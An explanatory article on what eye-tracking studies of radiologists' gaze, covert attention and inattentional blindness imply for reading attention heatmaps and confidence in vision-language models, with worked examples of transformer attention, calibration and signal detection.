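# What eye-tracking research on human gaze and confidence teaches about reading model attention

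## How gaze, model attention and confidence are measured

Eye tracking records where a person's eyes point and for how long. Psychologists have used it for about a century to study how people read and search, and radiology researchers have used it for decades to study how doctors find or miss abnormalities. The closest equivalent in AI research is an attention map, a picture computed from a neural network's internal numbers that shows how heavily the network drew on each part of an image or text. Both are usually shown as heatmaps laid over the input, and people tend to take warm colours in the right place as a sign that the answer had good grounds.

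In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of them with a nodule or mass. When the first radiologist read without computer assistance, gaze typically reached the nodule after 1.9 seconds, spent 1.2 seconds on it in total, and passed over 68% of the lung area.

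Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, asked several vision-language models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. These models, which include the medical model MedGemma-4B, take images and text and answer in text. If a model answers that the heart is enlarged, software can colour a 16-by-16 grid over the X-ray to show the model's attention. Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that the reassurance people feel when the hot squares land on the heart is not evidence for the answer.

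How much a reader looks at an image and how accurately they judge it are separate measurements. In Matsumoto's experiment, the second radiologist looked at the nodule for a median of 0.4 seconds and covered only 47% of the lungs, yet correctly judged 82% of the nodule images in the gaze analysis, compared with 70% and 64% for the other two radiologists. The second radiologist also raised far more false alarms, clearing only 63% of the healthy images, while the others cleared 95% and 97%. Three readers are enough to show that the measurements can differ, but far too few to establish anything general about gaze.

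### Recording gaze

Most modern eye trackers shine infrared light on the eye, as Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) explain in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. The light leaves a small bright reflection on the cornea, and a camera follows both this reflection and the centre of the pupil. The offset between the two changes as the eye turns, so software can use it to compute the direction of gaze.

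Converting gaze direction into a position on the screen requires calibration, in which the person looks at dots in known positions. This is separate from the calibration of confidence, discussed below. *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a public dataset of 3,032 recordings, for which the researchers used 13 dots. In the main phase, they recalibrated every 25 images and accepted an average error below 0.6 degrees. An error of 0.6 degrees is about 7 millimetres on a screen 65 centimetres away, enough to matter for a small nodule.

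An eye tracker records a long list of gaze positions, 1,000 per second in REFLACX and 60 per second in Matsumoto's experiment. Software sorts these into fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause of the eye on one spot, typically for a fifth to a third of a second, during which the person takes in detail. A saccade is the fast jump between two fixations, during which the person takes in almost no visual information. How the software separates the two depends partly on its settings. The REFLACX tracker used a speed threshold of 35 degrees per second for saccades, along with thresholds for distance and acceleration, and different settings would have produced somewhat different fixations from the same eye movements.

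Recordings are also often missing data. Matsumoto and colleagues kept only readings in which the tracker had captured more than half of the samples, which excluded 22 of one radiologist's 96 unassisted readings. This is why Dunn, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)*, ask researchers to report data loss along with sampling rate, calibration and processing steps.

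Three measures come up constantly in radiology:

- **Dwell time** is the total time the eyes rest on a given region. Someone has to draw the region; Matsumoto and colleagues used a box around the nodule plus a margin of about 1.1 degrees.
- **Time to first fixation** runs from the appearance of the image until the eyes first land on the region. Van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues (2016), in *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, treat it as a sign of how quickly a first overall impression guides the eyes to something suspicious.
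- **Image coverage** is the share of the image that the gaze passed over or near. Some researchers compute it from fixations alone, others from the whole gaze path, so percentages from different studies are not directly comparable.

In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) turned fixations into gaze heatmaps by placing a blurred spot on each one, stronger for longer fixations, and adding up the spots. Over 91 X-rays, the match between one radiologist's map and the average map of four others was 0.63, where 1 would be perfect. A plain outline of the lung region, with no gaze data, scored 0.64. Most of the apparent agreement arose because everybody reading a chest X-ray looks at the lungs, and a comparison between gaze and a model's map has to correct for this before it means much.

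Eye trackers don't register covert attention, which is attending to a place without moving the eyes there. Inferring thought from gaze also requires the eye-mind assumption that the eyes stay on what the mind is processing for as long as it is processing it.

### Attention in a transformer

Most current language and vision-language models use a network design called the transformer. It splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in text and small square patches in images, and represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. The network updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the step in which one token's vector takes in information from the others.

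For this step the network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The query of the token under update is compared with every token's key, and the better the match, the more of that token's value flows in. With *q* for the query, *kⱼ* and *vⱼ* for the key and value of token *j*, and *d* for the length of the query and key vectors, the calculation is:

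score: sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

attention weight: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

output: a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The middle line is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors have many components. The formula for all tokens at once is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the matrices Q, K and V contain the stacked queries, keys and values.

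This toy example has three image tokens. The query comes from the last word of a question about the heart and equals (2, 0, 2, 0), so *d* is 4 and √d is 2. In a real model, each value is also a vector, but this example uses a single number for each.

| Image patch | Key | q · k | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
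| Lung | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Blank border | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | −1 | −0.09 |

Nearly all of the 0.96 output comes from the lung patch, because the heart patch has a tiny value. A heatmap of the weights would still highlight the heart patch, because it leaves out the values.

A real model does this many times. Each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. MedGemma-4B has 34 layers. Researchers have to average the weights to get a single picture. In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) take the weights from the last token of the question to each image patch, average them over the heads of a layer, and arrange the averages in a square grid. Sadanandan and Behzadan average over layers 10 to 20 as well as over heads. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan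 and colleagues (2026) average over heads and over all the tokens of the answer.

These choices can change the map. Suppose the toy model has a second head with weights of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.89 on the same three patches. The averages are then 0.36, 0.15 and 0.49, and the blank border gets the most weight. The choice of layer also matters. For their illustrations, Liu and colleagues picked the layer whose map best matched a box drawn by experts. This gave the models the benefit of the doubt in a paper arguing that medical models attend to the wrong places, but in a product demonstration the same procedure would make a model's attention look better than it is.

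Researchers also summarize a map with single numbers. Mann and colleagues use spatial entropy, −Σ m log m, where *m* is the share of attention on each patch. Entropy is low when attention gathers on a few patches and high when it spreads out. The first toy head scores 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 for three equal weights. Mann and colleagues also count the separate hot spots. Neither number depends on where in the image the attention falls, so a map focused on the blank border would score the same as one focused just as sharply on the heart. Liu and colleagues measure location with an attention ratio, which divides the attention inside the experts' box by what the box would receive if attention were spread evenly. The ratio is about 2 for the heart patch in the table, compared with 1 for an even spread.

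### Accuracy, confidence, calibration and understanding

Accuracy, for both people and models, is the share of answers that match a reference standard. The standard itself may be unreliable. When the five REFLACX radiologists labelled the same X-rays in the first phase of the project, their agreement on consolidation, a common sign of pneumonia, was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

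Confidence is a person's or model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Researchers mostly measure people's confidence by asking them. The REFLACX radiologists rated their confidence in each abnormality they marked on a five-step scale, from "unlikely" (below 10%) to "consistent with" (above 90%). Behaviour can also indicate confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, mention rats that wait longer for a food reward after decisions they are surer of. There are more ways to measure confidence in models than in people.

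- *Stated confidence.* The user asks for it, and the model writes something like "70% sure".
- *Token probability.* A model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a researcher can read off the probability of the answer it gave. For longer answers, the researcher can ask the model in a second step whether its answer is true, and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false".
- *Agreement across repeated samples.* Mann and colleagues draw ten answers to the same question with some randomness switched on. If eight of the ten say yes, the score is 0.8.
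- *A hidden-state probe.* This is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict, from the model's internal activations, whether an answer is right.

The probe differs from the other measures because researchers supply the labels of right and wrong. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses that information or could report it. Steyvers and Peters note a similar but milder gap, in that token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

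Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of correct answers. If someone says they are 75% sure of each of a hundred answers and 75 are correct, they are well calibrated at that level. To score calibration, researchers commonly group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

Separating right answers from wrong ones is a different skill, and two statistics measure it. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

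A model can be decent at sorting its right answers from its wrong ones and still be overconfident. In an example from Steyvers and Peters, the token probabilities of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, reached a decent AUROC of 0.78 on multiple-choice questions, but its confidence was higher than its accuracy. AUROC also shifts with how well someone does the task itself, according to *The future of metacognition research*, so it doesn't measure self-knowledge alone. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes one correction from psychology, a ratio that divides how well confidence tracks correctness by ability at the task.

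Understanding is the hardest of the four to measure, and it has no agreed score. Teachers and psychologists test it in people by asking comprehension questions, or by having them explain an idea or apply it to a new case. The equivalent test for a model is to change its input and see whether the answer changes. The answer should stay the same when the question is reworded but change when the evidence is removed. LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model that Sadanandan and Behzadan tested, gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time, so it would be odd to say that it understood the images, however accurate its answers were.

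### The Attention-Confidence Assumption

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Is there a dog?" to illustrate how people read attention maps. If the model's attention focuses sharply on the dog, people assume that the model knows the answer. If attention is scattered or sits on the background, they assume that the model is making the answer up. The Attention-Confidence Assumption generalizes this to the claim that concentrated attention on the relevant region signals a trustworthy answer. This is a stronger claim than that attention plays a part in producing answers. Attention could play a part even if the sharpness of a map had no bearing on whether the answer was right, as the paper's experiments suggest.

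The analogy with gaze also shapes how people build models. Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through experts' eyes*, trained a chest X-ray model to reproduce the gaze of five radiologists, on the reasoning that gaze carries the radiologists' diagnostic method with it. Several inferences are packed together there, and they need separate evidence:

1. **From attended to processed.** The person or model took in what was at the attended place and used it.
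2. **From attended to correct.** Answers are right more often when gaze or attention falls on the relevant region than when it doesn't.
3. **From attended to expert.** A pattern of looking that resembles a specialist's is a sign of a specialist's skill, and copying the pattern brings some of the skill along.
4. **From attended to understood.** Someone whose eyes moved over a text in the right way grasped it, and a model that attended to the right words grasped the question.
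5. **From attended to confident.** Concentrated attention means that the person or model is sure, and has reason to be.

Radiology researchers generally assume that the longer a reader dwells on a spot, the less confident the reader is, according to the review *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*. A bright patch on a radiologist's gaze heatmap would then be a sign of doubt, whereas the same patch on a model's attention map is taken as a sign of confidence.

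## What a fixation shows about what a person has processed

The eye-mind assumption comes from a theory of reading that the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter published in 1980, based on how long people's eyes rested on each word of a text. According to Kliegl (1982), the theory assumed that readers finish all the mental work a word requires while they are still looking at it (the "immediacy assumption"), and that they process only the word they are looking at (the original, narrower meaning of "eye-mind assumption").

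If both were true, a gaze recording would be a running record of thought. Anyone who reads gaze this way, over a page or an X-ray, relies on some or all of these premises:

1. People process what they fixate.
2. People don't process what they don't fixate.
3. The eyes stay on something for as long as the mind works on it, so a longer look means more processing.
4. The pattern of looking reveals the kind of thinking behind it, such as searching, memorizing or being confused.

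Just and Carpenter found evidence that looking times track language processing. Language-related variables explained 72% of the variation in how long readers looked at different words. But Just and Carpenter first averaged each word's looking time over 14 readers, which cancels out much of the randomness in any single look, so the result is much weaker evidence about why one reader paused on one word. Kliegl also objected that the limits of vision could explain some of the effects Just and Carpenter attributed to language processing. For example, a long word might hold the eyes longer only because its far end is blurred.

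People usually attend to what they fixate. *People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements* (Clarke, Mahon and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments that led many researchers to conclude that people can't move their eyes to a place without attending to it. But people can attend to a place without noticing what is there. They often miss a change in a picture while looking straight at it. In one experiment, 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice a gorilla inserted into a lung scan, though their eyes rested on it for a third of a second on average.

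### Processing without fixating

People can process things they don't fixate. In the classic demonstration of covert attention, associated with Michael Posner's work around 1980, people keep their eyes on a central point while a cue indicates where a target will probably appear. They react faster when the target appears there. Clarke and colleagues describe a theory that covert attention is an eye movement the brain has prepared but not carried out.

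Covert attention also moves faster and more often than the eyes, as Wu and Wolfe (2019) point out in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review of several decades of radiology experiments. A radiologist's first eye movement to a nodule may therefore only confirm what the radiologist has already found through covert attention. Matsumoto's first radiologist typically took 1.9 seconds to look at a nodule, but may have noticed something earlier.

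People also take in information from an area around the point of fixation, which researchers call the useful field of view. Its size depends on the task. Someone looking at the centre of a clock face can see all twelve numbers at once, but may need several fixations to find one that is out of order. The field is limited because vision is less sharp away from the point of fixation, neighbouring shapes interfere with each other, and people can only attend to so much at a time.

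A group led by the radiologist Harold Kundel found that people searching for faint lung nodules did best within a radius of about 3.5 degrees around the point of fixation. On a screen 65 centimetres away, that is a circle about 8 centimetres across. In another experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, observers saw chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds, about as long as one fixation. They detected half as many nodules when the nodules were 5 degrees from the point of fixation.

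The choice between those two numbers strongly affects measures of image coverage. A circle with a radius of 5 degrees has about twice the area of one with a radius of 3.5 degrees, so a researcher who assumes the larger field could credit a radiologist with seeing up to twice as much of the image from the same eye movements. Wu and Wolfe therefore distrust absolute coverage figures. They have more faith in comparisons, such as a finding that readers covered more of the image in one condition than in another, provided the useful field of view was the same in both.

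Even a correct coverage figure wouldn't show that the reader had neglected the rest. Wu and Wolfe compare the task to looking for a pepper grinder in your own kitchen, where you don't check the floor because the grinder is never there. In one study of lung CT scans, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that tissue contained 75% of the nodules. They missed the other quarter, so the unsearched tissue mattered, but much less than its size would suggest.

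### What people can tell from a single glimpse

Brief-exposure experiments remove eye movements almost entirely. People make about four voluntary eye movements per second, so they have no time to look around an image that disappears after 200 milliseconds. Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for that long each, and the radiologists still classified about 70% correctly. With unlimited time, they were nearly perfect on the same kind of images. In a follow-up experiment that varied the exposure over the first half-second, performance levelled off after about 240 milliseconds.

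These results could still fit a looser version of the eye-mind assumption, in which a person processes whatever lies close enough to the point of fixation. The radiologists may have succeeded in some cases because the abnormality happened to be near the centre of their gaze. Experiments on mammograms are harder to explain this way.

Karla Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for between 250 milliseconds and 2 seconds, and asked whether they would call the patient back. The radiologists did better than chance at every duration. But when asked to mark the most suspicious place on a blank outline of the breast, they did no better than chance, however confident they were that the image was abnormal. If they had succeeded by glimpsing the lesion, they should have had some idea where it was.

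In a later experiment, the same group used images of the other breast, which had no visible signs of cancer. Radiologists could still distinguish these from the mammograms of healthy women at a rate better than chance. Another team, led by Patrick Brennan, found the same with mammograms taken three years before the women developed overt signs of cancer. Neither set of images contained a lesion to look at. Wu and Wolfe conclude that something about the texture of the breast tissue is abnormal and that experts have become sensitive to it.

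A gaze heatmap can't show this kind of processing, because the information doesn't belong to any one spot. But doing better than chance isn't enough to diagnose cancer, and the gap between 70% and near-perfect performance on chest X-rays suggests how much radiologists gain from looking around. They also have to look at or near fine detail to see it. Still, the glimpse experiments show that we can't conclude a radiologist learned nothing from a place just because they never looked at it.

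### Yarbus and the attempt to read a task from gaze

The best-known evidence that gaze reveals thought comes from a book by the Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus, published in English in 1967. Yarbus reported the eye movements of someone looking at Ilya Repin's painting *The Unexpected Visitor*, which shows a political prisoner coming home. The viewer mostly looked at faces when she had to judge the people's ages, but her gaze spread over the objects in the room when she had to judge how well off the family was.

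Yarbus tested only one viewer, who did seven tasks for three minutes each, but later studies have replicated the result with more people. *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, a recent paper that revisits the seven tasks, discusses a replication with 17 observers and another that used ordinary webcams. The webcam study lost the data from about half of its 53 participants but still reproduced key parts of the original finding.

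All of this shows that the task changes the gaze. Inferring thoughts from gaze requires the reverse, working out the task from eye movements, which *Cognitive strategies revealed by clustering eye movement transitions* calls the inverse Yarbus problem. In 2012 Michelle Greene, Tommy Liu and Jeremy Wolfe tried this and failed. Their observers looked at photographs of people for 10 seconds each, with one of four tasks: memorize the picture, guess the decade it came from, judge how well the people knew each other, or judge how wealthy they were (Borji, Lennartz and Pomplun, 2015).

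Greene's team gave a computer program summary measures of each recording, such as the number of fixations, their average length and the share of the image covered. The program identified the picture and even the viewer more accurately than chance, but it couldn't identify the viewer's task. Human judges who saw the gaze paths drawn over the pictures couldn't identify the task either.

Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, soon decoded the task from Greene's own recordings. *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis* did too, using more powerful algorithms, so at least part of the original failure lay in the analysis. Borji and Itti also recorded people doing Yarbus's seven tasks on 15 natural scenes. Their program picked the right task only 24% of the time, but guessing would have scored 14%, so gaze did contain information about the task.

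In *Classifying Mental States From Eye Movements During Scene Viewing* (2015), Kardan, Berman and colleagues had 72 students search scenes for an object, memorize them, or rate how much they liked them. All three tasks used the same images, so differences between images couldn't reveal the task. A program trained on some of a student's recordings identified the task in that student's other recordings 66% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 56% when the program was trained on other students' recordings instead. People evidently differ in how they look at scenes, so a gaze pattern that indicates searching in one person is a less reliable sign of it in another.

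People may stop searching once they have found the object, which could make the search task easy to identify. Kardan and colleagues checked for this by removing everything recorded after that point and shortening the recordings of the other tasks to match. The same program then scored 59% within a student and 49% across students, so the result didn't depend on what people did after finishing the search.

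The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference from Greene's experiment. Judging people's wealth and judging how well they know each other both send the eyes to the people and involve much the same kind of looking. Searching, memorizing and rating differ in pace. Kardan's students made about 22 fixations per image when searching, 25 when memorizing and 27 when rating, and the number of fixations was the program's most useful single measure. None of its seven measures recorded where in the picture the student was looking. The program's success is therefore evidence that the rhythm of eye movements differs between tasks, but it doesn't show what a hot spot on a gaze heatmap means.

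People are worse than the programs at telling a viewer's task from eye movements. In *Human classifier*, Bahle, Mills and Dodd (2017) showed students other people's eye movements and asked whether each viewer had been searching, memorizing or rating. In the first experiment, students recognized search 62% of the time when the fixations appeared as circles on a black background, but only 45% of the time when the same circles appeared over the original picture. The eye movements for each task came from a single viewer, so the students may partly have picked up on that person's style. In a second experiment with four viewers per task, recognition dropped to 47% without the picture and 35% with it, and the second figure is barely better than guessing.

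The picture made searching harder to recognize because the target, a nearly invisible letter, could be anywhere. The sign of searching was many short, widely spread fixations, and seeing the objects under them distracted students. The picture did help students recognize memorizing, but those who watched a video of the gaze moving over it were still right only about 40% of the time. No condition let them reliably recognize rating in both experiments. In *Interpreting Dynamic and Static Gaze Displays*, van Wermeskerken, Litchfield and van Gog (2017) reported somewhat more encouraging results. People could recognize which of three viewing instructions had produced a gaze display, whether the gaze was their own or someone else's.

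All these experiments also made the problem easier than it is in practice, because the program or judge chose from a short list of tasks that always included the right answer. Nobody has such a list of what a radiologist could be thinking while staring at the edge of a lung. The radiologist may, for example, be wondering whether the patient moved.

### Why long looks are weak evidence of confusion

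Reverse inference is reasoning from a response back to a mental state that could have produced it. It can mislead because several states can produce the same response. A person may look at one spot for a long time because they are confused, interested, checking carefully, or trying to make out a detail that is hard to see.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose that long dwell occurs in 80% of cases in which the viewer is confused and in 40% of the others, and that viewers are confused half the time. These numbers are invented. Out of 200 cases, 100 involve confusion, and 80 of those produce a long look. The other 100 produce 40 long looks. Of the 120 long looks in total, 80 come from confused viewers, so a long look means confusion only 67% of the time:

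P(confused | long dwell) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

The 80% is the probability of a long look given confusion. We want the probability of confusion given a long look, which can be very different. The table varies the invented numbers while keeping the 80% fixed.

| How often viewers are confused | Long dwell when not confused | Chance that a long look means confusion |
|---|---|---|
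| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 10% | 40% | 18% |
| 50% | 5% | 94% |

If confusion is rare, most long looks come from people who aren't confused, because there are so many more of them. In that case, a long look raises the probability of confusion from 10% to 18%, but anyone who took it as a sign of confusion would still be wrong about four times out of five. As the last row shows, long looks would be a good sign of confusion only if they were rare in people who aren't confused, so a researcher has to measure those people too. A study that records only confused people can't support the inference from a long look to confusion, even if it finds that most of them stare.

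### Memory for one's own gaze

People know very little about where they have looked, so asking them is a poor way to check an interpretation of their gaze. Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe (2016), in *You think you know where you looked?*, had people view a scene for three seconds and then spot what had changed in a new version of it. On a quarter of the trials, the researchers instead asked them to click on 12 places where they thought they had just looked, which is roughly the number of fixations people make in three seconds. The clicks weren't random, but they were no more accurate than the same people's guesses about where somebody else would have looked in that scene. People know that a viewer of an office scene would probably look at the mug on the desk, and they seem to use the same knowledge to work out where they looked themselves.

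In *Even if I showed you where you looked, remembering where you just looked is hard*, Kok, Aizenman and colleagues (2017) measured how far people's reported fixations overlapped with their real ones. The overlap was 26%, compared with 21% for chance and a ceiling of 66%. Live feedback, in which a spotlight followed people's gaze and dimmed the rest of the screen, raised the overlap only to 28%.

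There is some evidence, however, that people can recognize their own fixations. Foulsham and Kingstone (2013), in *Where have eye been?*, asked people to pick their own fixations from two sets, and they did better than chance. They found it easiest when the other set was random places or fixations from a different picture. When it was another person's fixations on the same picture, they were right only 55% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

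Clarke and colleagues suspected that even this small success didn't come from memory of eye movements. They had people search for targets in *Where's Wally?* scenes and later pick out their own gaze path from a pair. People could do this only when the other path came from someone looking for a different target, because they could tell the targets apart by where the paths ended. In a second experiment, people viewed a scene for three seconds, named some objects from it, and then said whether they had looked directly at particular objects. Their answers depended mainly on whether they had named the object, and hardly on whether they had fixated it. They were applying the eye-mind assumption to themselves, inferring that they had looked at an object because they remembered it.

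In *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness*, Mahon, Clarke and Hunt (2018) made irrelevant objects appear suddenly on a screen, which tends to draw people's eyes against their intentions. People reported about a quarter of these unintended eye movements, and were more likely to notice one if their eyes had stayed on the object longer. The amount of attention the object had received, as the researchers measured it, made no such difference. This modestly supports treating dwell time as a sign of processing, at least of the kind that people can report.

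People are almost entirely unaware of some of their eye movements. Klanke, Ohl and colleagues (2026), in *In pursuit of saccade awareness*, studied the small jumps the eyes make to catch up with a moving target. They used a striped pattern that was normally invisible in the experiment but became visible when the eyes made such a jump. Even with this immediate feedback, people's ability to tell whether they had made a jump was close to zero, and training didn't improve it.

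Wu and Wolfe suspect that the same blind spot contributes to errors in radiology, particularly with CT scans, where a reader scrolls back and forth through many slices. A radiologist who says they checked the whole left lung may be describing what they usually do rather than what they did on this scan.

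## Lesions that radiologists look at and still miss

In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded clinicians' eye movements while the clinicians searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. They had looked at or near about 70% of the nodules they missed, so most of the misses were not caused by failing to look at that part of the image.

Kundel's team sorted the misses using two measurements, how close the eyes came to the nodule and how long they stayed there. Brunyé and colleagues give the cut-offs as 2.8 degrees, which is about 3 centimetres on a screen 65 centimetres away, and 600 milliseconds. The classification has three steps:

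1. If no fixation landed within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, the miss is a *search error*.
2. If the eyes came that close but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds, it is a *recognition error*. The reader looked at the nodule, but apparently didn't pick it out from the background.
3. If the eyes stayed for longer than 600 milliseconds, it is a *decision error*. The reader supposedly noticed something suspicious and then wrongly dismissed it.

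About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. These names describe what happened in the reader's mind, but an eye tracker measures only how close the gaze came to the lesion and how long it stayed there. Inferring the type of error from those measurements requires some version of the eye-mind assumption.

Suppose that three readers call the same X-ray normal although it contains a nodule. The fixations in this example are invented.

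| Reader | Fixations closest to the nodule | Time within 2.8° | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 260 ms at 3.2° | 0 ms | Search error |
| B | 280 ms at 1.4° | 280 ms | Recognition error |
| C | 250 ms at 0.9°, 230 ms at 2.5°, 210 ms at 1.6° | 690 ms | Decision error |

Two of these labels depend on the radius. With a radius of 3.5 degrees, reader A's miss would become a recognition error. With a radius of 2 degrees, reader C's miss would too, because the time spent on the nodule would be only 460 milliseconds. The larger radius matches the useful field of view for faint nodules described earlier, so reader A may well have taken in something from the nodule without "looking at" it.

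### How long radiologists look before right and wrong answers

A reader can also find a nodule, raise a false alarm, or make a correct rejection by looking at healthy tissue and not reporting it. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* compares dwell times for these outcomes across several chest X-ray studies. In one of them, by Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), readers looked for more than a second at 65% of the nodules they missed. They spent an average of 3.1 seconds on the missed nodules they fixated.

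Readers made correct rejections much faster, 50% to 80% of them within the first second. In a related study, whenever readers looked at a spot for more than three seconds and didn't report it, they were wrong, although the review warns against generalizing from a single study.

Readers looked longest at the places where they raised false alarms, longer than at the real nodules they reported. They also looked longer at the nodules they missed than at healthy tissue they didn't report. So longer looks tended to go with wrong answers, whether or not the reader reported a nodule.

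The likely reason is that radiologists can dismiss most healthy tissue at once. They linger over places that look somewhat like a nodule, and those are the places where they can miss a real nodule or report one that isn't there. Long dwell shows that the reader found the spot hard to judge, but it may not cause the error.

Radiologists' total dwell time on nodules they missed was similar to their total dwell time on nodules they correctly reported. Without their answers, then, we can't tell from a hot spot on a gaze heatmap whether they reported the nodule. This is direct evidence against inferring that people are right about something because they looked at it, at least when they are searching for faint nodules.

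Radiologists sometimes look only briefly at the nodules they miss. In studies that varied how many abnormalities radiologists expected, those who expected many spent 1.75 seconds on the nodules they found and only 0.31 seconds on those they missed. By the 600-millisecond rule, a typical miss by these radiologists would be a recognition error, whereas most of the misses in the 2004 study would be decision errors.

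### The gorilla in the lung scan

Radiologists can also look straight at something large and not notice it. In the gorilla experiment mentioned earlier, published in 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe had 24 radiologists search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule and spread over five slices. Afterward, the researchers asked increasingly specific questions about whether the radiologists had seen anything unusual. Twenty had missed the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

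People easily detected the gorilla in control conditions, so it wasn't hard to see. Twenty-five people with no medical training were worse than the radiologists at finding nodules, and all of them missed the gorilla.

The radiologists spent nearly 6 seconds on the five slices but an average of only 329 milliseconds on the gorilla, so Wu and Wolfe classify most of these misses as recognition errors. If that average covers all 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla, including the eight who never looked straight at it, the other 12 must have averaged about 550 milliseconds. That is close to the cut-off, so some of their misses may count as decision errors under the rule. But it seems very unlikely that any of them saw a gorilla and decided it was normal.

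Wu and Wolfe argue that radiologists searching for nodules can miss a gorilla because they direct attention to small, round, white things, and a gorilla has the wrong shape and colour. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object because attention is on something else.

Radiologists have objected that gorillas don't occur in lungs, whereas a real unexpected finding is at least possible. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic experiment. Fifty radiologists searched seven chest CT scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three failed to report the breast mass and 15 the lymph nodes. The breast mass lay outside the chest wall, away from where they were searching, so some of the failures to report it may have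 been plain search errors.

Hults and colleagues are cautious about calling such misses inattentional blindness. Radiologists know that a scan may contain other abnormalities, and someone who spots one surprise may start looking for more. The gorilla is a cleaner test because nobody expects it. But the experiment provides little evidence on whether expertise protects against such misses, since only four of the 49 people tested noticed the gorilla. In a later online survey with a gorilla's head hidden in a chest X-ray, 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees reported it, and experience made little difference.

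### Whether people take in what they fail to notice

Someone who says they didn't notice an object may still have taken in something about it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that tested this with more than 25,000 people. In the first, people judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared to one side, and the researchers asked whether people had noticed anything unusual.

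About 29% said no. The researchers then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had denied noticing anything, 64% picked the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

People were also reluctant to say that they had noticed something. To measure this, Nartker's team showed some people no extra object and asked them the same question. In the fifth experiment, in which a brightly coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds, 71% of those who saw the display with the shape said yes, as did 7% of those who saw the display without it. Signal detection theory, a standard way of separating what people can perceive from how willing they are to say yes, uses these two rates:

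sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.55 − (−1.45) ≈ 2.0

bias: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ [0.55 + (−1.45)] ≈ 0.45

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A *d′* of zero would mean that people couldn't tell the two displays apart, and a positive *c* means they leaned towards saying no. A group with the same sensitivity but no such leaning would have missed the shape about 16% of the time, compared with the 29% who denied noticing it.

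The people who said no retained little information about the shape. In that fifth experiment, their *d′* was 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for its form, and they did no better than chance at saying which side it had been on.

The journal published its reviewers' objections alongside the paper, and one reviewer estimated how many people who denied noticing the line still knew something about it. In the first experiment, 107 people denied noticing the line. When asked which side it was on, 68 of them picked the correct side and 39 the wrong one. If 39 people guessed wrong, about 39 others must have guessed right by luck, which leaves 29 who knew something. Moving those 29 out of the "blind" group lowers the rate of inattentional blindness from 29% to 21%, so most of it remains. Nartker and colleagues replied that this calculation wrongly divides people into those who saw the line and those who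 didn't, because perception comes in degrees.

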